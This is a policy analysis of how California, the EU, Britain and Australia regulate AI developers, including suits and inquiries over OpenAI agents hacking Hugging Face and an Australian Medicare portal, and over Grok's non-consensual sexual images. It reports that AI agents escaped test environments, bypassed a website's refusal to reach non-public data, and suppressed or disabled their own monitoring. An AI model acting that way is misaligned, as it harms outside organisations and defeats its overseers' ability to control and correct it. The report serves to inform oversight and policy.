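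At a debate on 1 December, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, cited online-safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the information they can use to do so. He added that smaller companies suffer most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). These are good arguments about state AI law in general, but they apply much less to SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, which have nearly identical definitions and put their heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

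The best argument for a national rule is that catastrophic risks cross state lines. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, accepts that the federal government should handle them, but he opposes a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". There is no binding federal rule, so preempting the state laws now would leave developers with no legal duty to publish a framework or report an incident. All three state laws already provide for developers to meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard. The Illinois law also requires that standard to include independent audits.

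CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the terms of the September 2026 White House accord as voluntary, so a signatory that never hires the outside auditor it promised breaks no law. California's SB 53 could make some of the accord's promises enforceable. If a large developer included the outside auditor in its published framework, the state could penalise it for failing to use one.

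### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The most important state action so far relies on older laws. California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who also supervises OpenAI's charitable foundation, subpoenaed the company at the end of September and sued it on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026).

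The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta claims OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community, and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that he wants a judge to order changes to how the company operates and make it give up profits from the risky conduct. Either would constrain OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine. SB 53 allows the lawsuit because it leaves companies' duties under other laws intact.

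OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. This is a fair point about whether OpenAI was unusually careless, but it doesn't answer the allegation that its test environment was easy to escape. Bonta will have to persuade the court that internal tests that led to an attack on one company endangered the public. He also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

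It's uncertain whether OpenAI had to report the July attack under SB 53. The attack isn't known to have injured anyone or caused anything close to $1 billion of damage, so it would probably count as a critical safety incident only if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and materially increased catastrophic risk. No penalty under SB 53 had been reported by the start of December 2026.

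## The European Union's rules for developers based elsewhere

Both California and the European Commission, the EU's executive, have questioned OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission sent its questions under the AI Act, a law the EU adopted in 2024. OpenAI is an American company, but the Act applies to it because it offers its models in the EU.

### How the Act reaches a foreign developer

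The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the text of Article 2 in ETO AGORA's collection. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists downloads, apps, cloud services and connections that let a customer's software send requests to the model as ways to do this.

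Under the Commission's guidelines, a model can be on the EU market even if the company never sells it. For example, a Californian firm might keep its best model to itself but use it to run the fraud checks in a payment service it sells in Spain. That model could count as being on the EU market because the service depends on it. The guidelines aren't binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

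Every developer under these rules must keep technical documentation, tell business customers what its model can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. These duties began on 2 August 2025. For models released before then, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

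Developers of the most capable models have further duties because of the models' *systemic risk*. The definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers risks that come from the abilities of such models, significantly affect the EU market and can spread widely. The Act presumes that a model has these abilities if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. The Commission can also designate smaller models, and developers can try to persuade it that a larger one doesn't pose systemic risk.

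A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it, which may be well before the end of training. It must then:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

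A developer that publishes a model's weights is exempt from some of the ordinary paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. CSIS finds that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. For example, they cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which the state laws leave out.

### What the code's safety chapter asks for

The Act does not specify how thoroughly a developer must test, so in July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice written by independent experts. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, or explain to the Commission why another method is adequate.

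The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its signatories promise to write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must assess four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They also promise to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

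The chapter sets deadlines for reporting incidents based on their severity. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to people or property.

The signatories' strictest promise is to continue developing, releasing or using a model after the tests only if its risks stay within a limit they set in advance. SB 53 contains no such rule. However, each company chooses its own limit and can revise it if it explains the change to the AI Office. It's unclear whether the AI Office would accept a limit that depends on how close competitors are, as Anthropic's promise to pause now does.

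The public also learns less than it does under SB 53. Signatories give the AI Office detailed reports on their models, but they have to publish only summaries, and only if publication is needed to deal with a systemic risk.

### Who signed and who refused

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the code's signatories. Google signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said he hoped the code would give Europeans access to secure AI tools, but worried that it could slow approvals, expose trade secrets and depart from European copyright law.

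xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said it supported AI safety, but called the copyright provisions an overreach and the other parts of the code and the Act harmful to innovation.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. PPC Land reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal on 18 July 2025, the same day the Commission released its guidelines on the Act. He said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta may also have had a practical reason to refuse. It published the weights of its main models at the time, and since nobody can recall published weights, promises about managing risks after release would be harder for Meta to keep.

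That can't be the whole explanation, because the French developer Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models and signed all three chapters. Mistral sells to European governments and companies, so a reputation for following European rules is probably more valuable to it than to Meta.

Google, xAI and Meta are all American but responded to the code in three different ways, so their home country doesn't explain their choices. Meta must still comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the code, because the code is only one way to comply.

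### Powers and fines since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office relied on cooperation and was lenient with signatories that hadn't yet put every commitment into practice. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to enforce the rules. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. In extreme cases it can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

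The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine. If $T$ is a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, the maximum is

$$F_{\max} = \max(0.03\,T,\ €15\text{ million}).$$

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion | 3% |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and below that the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. The actual fine can be much lower, because the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the company made under the code. It can fine a developer only for intentional or negligent conduct, which includes withholding information or refusing access to a model. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase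 the fine.

Even so, these sums are far larger than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. An order to withdraw a model could cost a company still more. If the company with €50 billion in turnover earned €10 billion a year from one model in the EU, a two-month withdrawal would cost it about €1.7 billion in sales.

The AI Office may struggle to use these powers. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that it has about 125 staff, and that the EU needed months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American export order. An unnamed EU official said this could happen again. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, but these won't help if the US government stops a developer from giving the Commission its model.

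### The first requests for information

The AI Office soon sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set, about safety, security and outside evaluations, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office.

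In the autumn, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on other organisations. Anthropic had disclosed in July that Claude broke into the systems of three organisations during security tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, a configuration error at its testing partner, Irregular, had given the model real internet access. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor.

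Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. By the start of December, it hadn't announced formal proceedings against either company or imposed a fine under these rules.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, has said that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She added that such warnings might be partly marketing. But enforcement is politically difficult, because President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

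### A gap for models in testing

The Act may not cover the attacks because they happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubts about whether it covers models that escape from a test environment, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute its scope. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market (IAPP, *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*). The exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials, so it fits an accidental escape poorly.

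Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped lead the negotiations on the Act, argue that this leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replies that the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

The Commission has a good argument if the escaped model was already on sale. Its developer must then reduce systemic risks from the model's development as well as its use, and a badly isolated test is plausibly one of them. The argument is weaker if the model has never been released. The Commission might claim that the company was already using it for work essential to its products, which would count as placing it on the market. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 European and American legal texts and found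 that many could cover internal use under certain interpretations. A court would still have to accept the interpretation, and a developer that kept a model strictly for research would have a strong defence.

### Bradford's five conditions

The EU could influence developers outside Europe even if it never fined one. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term *Brussels effect* for cases where companies apply EU rules worldwide because that is easier than treating Europe separately. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Apple, which switched to USB-C chargers globally after the EU required them.

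Bradford sets out five conditions. The market must be too large to abandon. The regulator must have the expertise and power to enforce its rules, and those rules must be stricter than the rules elsewhere. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers, so that a company can't escape them by relocating. Finally, making a separate version of the product for Europe must be costly.

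The table applies these conditions to two duties: testing a model for dangerous abilities during training, and putting machine-readable marks on AI-generated images. The marks became compulsory in August, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

| Condition | Testing during training | Marking images |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Yes, about 450 million people | Yes |
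| Regulatory capacity | Doubtful, since the office needs experts and access to unreleased models | Better, since officials can check the images |
| Strict rules | Broad, but companies set their own risk limits | Yes, though California has passed a similar law |
| Targets that can't easily move | Yes for models on sale in the EU; uncertain for internal ones | Yes, because the users are in the EU |
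| Costly to split | Yes, because one model serves every country | Technically no, because software can add marks by location |

In theory, a developer could easily mark images as AI-generated only for customers in the EU, but images made elsewhere can end up there. The Act also covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output that people use in the EU, according to *Article 2*. If a customer in Texas makes an unmarked image and a German newspaper prints it, the developer could have a legal problem, so it might prefer to mark every image.

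Testing itself seems a good candidate for the Brussels effect, but delaying a release because of the results does not. Let $w$ be the extra cost of applying a European rule outside the EU, and $s$ the cost of treating Europe separately. A company that wants to stay in the EU market will apply the rule everywhere if

$$w < s.$$

Suppose a developer spends $20 million testing a model for the AI Office. The results are valid in every country, so $w$ is close to zero. If the tests go badly and the office demands a two-month delay, delaying the release everywhere might cost the developer $2 billion in sales, $1.6 billion of it outside the EU. Geoblocking the EU for two months might cost $5 million to set up, so the developer would delay the model there and release it on time elsewhere.

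Delaying a model's release only in Europe would protect Europeans from some harms, such as manipulation by a chatbot, but it would do little against a pandemic that someone in another country started with the model's help. So for the most serious risks, the EU may be able to make a developer find out that a model is dangerous but unable to protect Europe from it.

Writing in about mid-2025, Lancieri and colleagues considered a Brussels effect in AI unlikely in the short to medium term because countries see AI as a matter of security and economic rivalry. They expect governments to cooperate in some areas and act independently in others. Their view seems right for the Act as a whole, though particular duties could still spread.

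### Global changes, late releases and European versions

After Italy's data-protection authority restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI made some changes worldwide and others only in Italy or the EU. It first blocked the service in Italy. In late April it let users everywhere turn off their chat history so that OpenAI wouldn't train on their conversations, and ChatGPT returned to Italy three days later. OpenAI limited its new age check to Italy, and offered a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training only to people in the EU. OpenAI may have already been planning the history setting, so the timing is only weak evidence that Italy's restriction prompted it.

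Several companies have released products late in Europe. Google launched its Bard chatbot there in July 2023, about four months after its first release, following questions from the Irish data-protection regulator. Apple held back its AI features for iPhones in 2024 and blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. Meta's AI assistant arrived in March 2025, about 18 months after its American launch, in a version that could chat but not generate images. Meta's licences for some of its open-weight models also barred companies based in the EU from using the versions that handle images.

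These cases show that developers can treat Europe separately, but they aren't good evidence about the AI Act's safety duties because the disputes mostly concerned personal data and competition. There is no well-documented case of a developer holding a model back from Europe because of the Act's safety chapter.

There is also little evidence that the chapter changed practice worldwide. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the code existed, and the code drew on them. CSIS describes the process as governments and companies influencing each other. xAI is a more plausible example of the chapter's influence. It missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished framework, then published one in August, about three weeks after signing the safety chapter. However, it had already promised a framework to other governments at a summit in Seoul, and California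 was about to require one.

### Companies' influence on the rules

Companies, including European ones, also shaped the Act. In late 2023 Mistral and other European developers argued that strict duties on general-purpose models would stop them from catching up with American rivals. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. France, Germany and Italy then proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The EU kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest for models with systemic risk. Lancieri and colleagues cite Mistral as a company that partly succeeded in pushing regulators away from the public interest towards its own. This may overstate Mistral's influence, since governments had their own reasons for wanting a European competitor.

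In July 2025 the chief executives of Mistral, Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and dozens of other European companies asked the EU to suspend major parts of the Act for two years. Mistral signed the code later that month. The two positions may be consistent, because a company can dislike a law and still want to be known for following it.

A year later the companies got part of what they wanted. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, now begin on 2 August 2028. The European Commission attributed its proposal to practical problems that companies and others had raised in 2025 consultations. Technical standards were also late, so it's hard to say how much the lobbying contributed.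 Separately, the EU shelved planned liability rules that would have made it easier to hold developers responsible for harm.

The Omnibus didn't delay the safety duties for general-purpose models, and it added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

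## Grok's images and the Australian Medicare breach

The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Around January 2026, users used Grok to make sexualised images of real people in many countries. That June, during an internal OpenAI test, an AI agent got into non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Both developers are American, but foreign governments had far more leverage over a chatbot their residents used than Australia had over an agent in an internal test.

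### How the images spread

Grok has its own app and website, and an account on X, the social network that xAI bought in 2025. Anyone on X could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. Requests surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a campaign group's estimate, extrapolated from a sample, of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

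xAI had to choose whether to restrict a feature that was bringing it a lot of attention. It had few people to warn it about the risks. Vergnolle cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. By the end of that year the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users, or about 28 million for each member of a team of three.

| Date | Change by X or xAI | Government action |
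|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2026 | | India orders X to review Grok and report within 72 hours |
| 5 January | | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, gives X until 9 January to explain itself |
| 8–9 January | Grok's account stops making images for non-paying users who reply to it | |
| 10–11 January | | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
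| 14 January | Worldwide limit on editing through Grok's account; geoblocking of some other images | California opens an investigation a few hours earlier |
| 23 January | | Malaysia restores access |
| 26 January | | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| 1 February | | Indonesia restores access |
| By 14 October | Pornographic image-making blocked for British internet addresses | Ofcom narrows its investigation |

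India had warned X that it could lose its legal immunity for what its users post. According to Indian officials, X then admitted mistakes, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. The Nightly's *X blocks Grok from editing real people into bikinis after abuse allegations* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited an analysis of 20,000 Grok images in which more than half showed people in minimal clothing. Many governments were pressing the company by 14 January, so the timing doesn't show which of them persuaded it to act.

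### Worldwide and geoblocked changes

After the first restriction, users who didn't pay could still edit images on X's desktop site, in the standalone Grok app, or by long-pressing a picture in the X app (TechSpot, 2026).

On 14 January, X announced two rules. The first stopped Grok's account worldwide from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The second covered generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, through Grok's account or the version of Grok built into X. DW quotes the company as saying it would geoblock this only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Britain was one of them, but users in countries with no such law could still generate the images.

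The worldwide rule worked unevenly. The Washington Times (2026) found the next day that non-paying users could still change images with X's edit button. Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain then tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked for sexualised or humiliating versions and often told Grok that the subject had not consented. NDTV's *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent* relays the results:

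| Test dates | Prompts | Sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

With so few prompts, chance could plausibly explain the drop. But Grok's public account was no longer producing such images in the earlier numbers, so the changes did reduce the public humiliation. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same prompts every time. Their developers are American too, so knowing xAI's home country wouldn't have helped predict what Grok did.

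Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that WIRED still found dozens of non-consensual sexual images of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website in June. Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) adds that Canada's privacy commissioner had seen no evidence yet that the new limits worked.

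Geoblocking also depends on the user's location rather than the victim's. Suppose someone in Texas uses Grok to undress a woman in Manchester in a photo. A block on British users doesn't stop him from making the image, and her colleagues may see it if he posts it. Britain's Online Safety Act doesn't fully solve this, because it protects people in Britain from seeing illegal content. Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, notes that the Act doesn't require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see. A user in Manchester could also get around the block with a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

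### What British and European regulators could reach

The UK's Online Safety Act regulates social networks more fully than chatbots. If Grok posts an illegal image on X, Ofcom can investigate whether X did enough to prevent it or take it down. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it generally can't investigate when a user makes the same image in a private conversation with the standalone app. The main exceptions are chatbots that search the internet, let users share images with each other, or produce pornography, which must be behind age checks.

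xAI nevertheless made several changes to the standalone service after talking to Ofcom. By October it had stopped British users from viewing or making pornographic images with Grok, and had barred its companion chatbots from sexually explicit conversations with them. Ofcom also says that xAI restricted images of real people in revealing clothing in January, though Reuters' tests that month raise doubts about how well this worked.

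Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop doing business with the site, or internet providers to block it. On 14 October it narrowed its investigation to X's duties on illegal content, because X had fixed a separate weakness in its age checks. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open, with no finding against X.

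The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European investigation concerns whether X did this properly when it added Grok. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The duty to assess risks achieves little if a platform can leave a dangerous feature out of its assessment.

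The Commission had not published a decision by 3 December. Vergnolle says American officials are pressing Europe to enforce the law less, but this pressure hasn't stopped enforcement entirely. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over other breaches, and MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply.

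### xAI's legal form and Musk's control

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. Keeping it probably wouldn't have prevented the images, because in Nevada, as in Delaware, the people a company harms can't sue over how its directors weigh the public benefit.

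In February 2026, SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, and xAI has its headquarters in California. The company Ofcom is investigating as the provider of X is Irish. Listing a single home country for the group would leave out most of these differences.

The merger made xAI a subsidiary, as DeepMind is, but Musk also controls the parent. A regulatory filing from before SpaceX sold shares to the public showed that he held about 42% of its stock and 79% of the votes. OpenAI's directors did dismiss Altman, though he returned within days. Nobody inside SpaceX can remove Musk without his agreement while he holds a majority of the votes, and the company has no mission guardians. Shareholders may also find it hard to sue on the company's behalf, because Texas lets listed companies require them to hold up to 3% of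 the stock first.

### Who can still restrain a controlling founder

Customers are a weak restraint on xAI here because many of the people in the images weren't customers and had no subscription to cancel. Some paying customers may also like the looser rules.

Advertisers have tried to pressure X before, and many left after Musk bought the network in 2022. In 2024 X sued a trade group and several companies over what it called an illegal boycott, and the group closed its brand-safety programme within days. X is now a small part of a much larger company, so losing advertisers would hurt Musk less.

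Apple and Google have more power because removing an app from their stores would cut off new users worldwide. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that in January three Democratic senators asked both companies to remove X. Both companies kept the app. xAI had already sued Apple in 2025, claiming that its store favoured ChatGPT, and Google sells a rival chatbot, so either company could expect an antitrust claim if it removed Grok. The EU is trying to get them to do more. On 2 December the Commission asked both stores how they keep out apps that undress people, according to The Brussels Times.

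Investors didn't hold xAI back either. It announced a $20 billion funding round on 6 January, while the images were still spreading. xAI and X together lost about $6.4 billion from operations in 2025, which might have made them vulnerable to cautious lenders, but SpaceX can now cover such losses from its other businesses. InternetUA reports that SpaceX told investors in May it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, some of them about Grok. That is about a sixth of xAI's 2025 revenue, but SpaceX can easily afford it.

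Courts and regulators can act without Musk's consent, though they are slow. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of his children, sued xAI in New York in January over images of her. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March, and the British MP Jess Asato sued in June. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that two Democratic attorneys general have sued several of Musk's companies. xAI has also sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026). That suit may deter other users, but by bringing it xAI also presents the problem as the user's fault rather than the product's.

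A court's power over Musk personally depends on where he is. French police searched X's Paris offices in February, and prosecutors summoned him to a hearing in April. He didn't attend, and the prosecutors said they could continue without him.

### The breach in Australia

OpenAI's agent was researching public medical spending for an internal evaluation, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. When a government statistics portal refused some of its requests, the agent bypassed the refusal and accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

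The breach happened on 18 June US time, early on 19 June in Canberra. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), OpenAI found the breach on 11 August during a review it began after the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at a public inbox for reporting security flaws.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November to trace the response to the warning. Staff didn't see the warning email for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

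The delay therefore has three parts:

| Period | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 11 August | 54 days | Neither OpenAI nor Australia had noticed the breach |
| 11 August to 10 September | 30 days | OpenAI knew and was investigating |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The warning was moving through the Australian government |

A law requiring companies to report within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened only the middle period, to three days. Shortening the first period would have required OpenAI to watch its agents as they worked, or Services Australia to notice the intrusion itself.

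When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, he said he had complained to Altman about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Little data was at stake, but the agent had ignored a clear refusal and might do the same with a more important system.

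### The hearing in Sydney and the law

OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. As Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports, he said the company should have told those affected much sooner, even with incomplete information. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

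OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public. It had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents and was spending over $500,000 a day to search its records for more. Kwon said alignment's share of the company's computing power had risen to a low double-digit percentage. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company knew of no such incidents involving Australian government sites.

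Australia had no dedicated AI safety law for the committee to apply. Its Criminal Code makes it an offence to intentionally access restricted data while knowing that the access is unauthorised. The offence covers conduct abroad if the result occurs in Australia, so being based abroad wouldn't protect OpenAI. Intent would be harder to prove, because OpenAI's researchers had asked for information about medical spending, and an agent isn't a person who can commit a crime. Prosecutors can attribute intent to a company that authorised or permitted an offence, including through a culture that tolerated it. They would probably need evidence that managers knew their agents were breaking into websites and let them continue.

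OpenAI also doesn't seem to have broken any Australian duty to report. Australia's data breach notification rules concern personal information, and officials told the responsible minister in September that the incident had no regulatory implications. California's reporting law probably wouldn't have covered such a minor breach, and any report under it would have gone to Californian officials rather than the Australian government.

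Albanese ordered an urgent review. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) says the review would include advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal police. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents. OpenAI told the committee it would welcome mandatory reporting. By the start of December, no criminal charge had been reported.

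### When blocking a product helps

A country can usually make a developer restrict a product if the restriction would cost the developer less than leaving the market. Suppose a chatbot earns $120 million a year in a country, including $2 million from sexualised images. A one-month block would cost the company $10 million, so it would rather give up the images.

Indonesia blocked Grok for about three weeks and Malaysia for twelve days. Both governments restored access after the company added safeguards or promised to. The blocks immediately protected residents from Grok's own service, but by lifting them, the governments gave up leverage before anyone had independently shown that the safeguards worked.

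Brazil had used stronger pressure in 2024. A Supreme Court judge blocked X for more than five weeks after it defied orders to suspend accounts and failed to appoint a legal representative. He also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. X then complied and paid its fines. SpaceX now owns X and Grok, so other governments might also put pressure on Musk through Starlink, which needs local licences to operate, although some of them depend on its satellites.

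Blocking would have done much less in the Medicare case. Australia could have blocked ChatGPT, but the agent was running in OpenAI's own test and could still have reached any public website. The block would only have worked as a punishment, and it would also have hurt Australian workers and businesses. It might also have provoked the US government, which had already criticised Australia's rules for American technology companies.

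Australia did have some indirect leverage over OpenAI, because the company wants Australian customers and has announced plans for a large data centre in Sydney. That may help explain why it sent a senior executive to the hearing. A foreign developer with no Australian business could have ignored the committee.

At the hearing, Kwon suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. The advice is sensible because criminals can use agents too, but it leaves the victims to pay for protection against a developer's tests. The government had already decided to move the portal's data to a better-protected site.

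| | Grok's images | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Company's changes | Limits on images, some worldwide and some by country | Search for past incidents; more computing power for alignment |
| Admission of fault | Mistakes admitted to India, according to officials there | Public apology and testimony in Sydney |
| Fines | None from Ofcom or the European Commission by early December | None known |
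| Compensation | Claims before the courts | None known |
| New law | EU ban; British offence of creating intimate images without consent, in force since February | Legislation planned for 2027 |

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack could do more to protect Australian websites than anything the Australian government has obtained so far. If the court ordered OpenAI to change its tests, the company couldn't avoid the order by withdrawing a product from California. Australian officials have no part in the case, and the judge doesn't have to consider what they want.

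## DeepSeek and Manus under Chinese and foreign rules

xAI could change what Grok drew in Britain because Grok runs on xAI's own computers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gives up most of that control when it publishes its models' weights. It has stayed in China, but both the Chinese and American governments limit what it can do. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore and sold itself to Meta, and China then ordered the parties to undo the sale.

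### Liang Wenfeng's control of DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 and funded it with profits from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. The company took no outside money until 2026, when it raised more than $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports that Liang held nearly 90% of DeepSeek beforehand and supplied about $3 billion of the new money himself. Most other investors had to invest through a limited partnership he manages, and they can't sell for five years.

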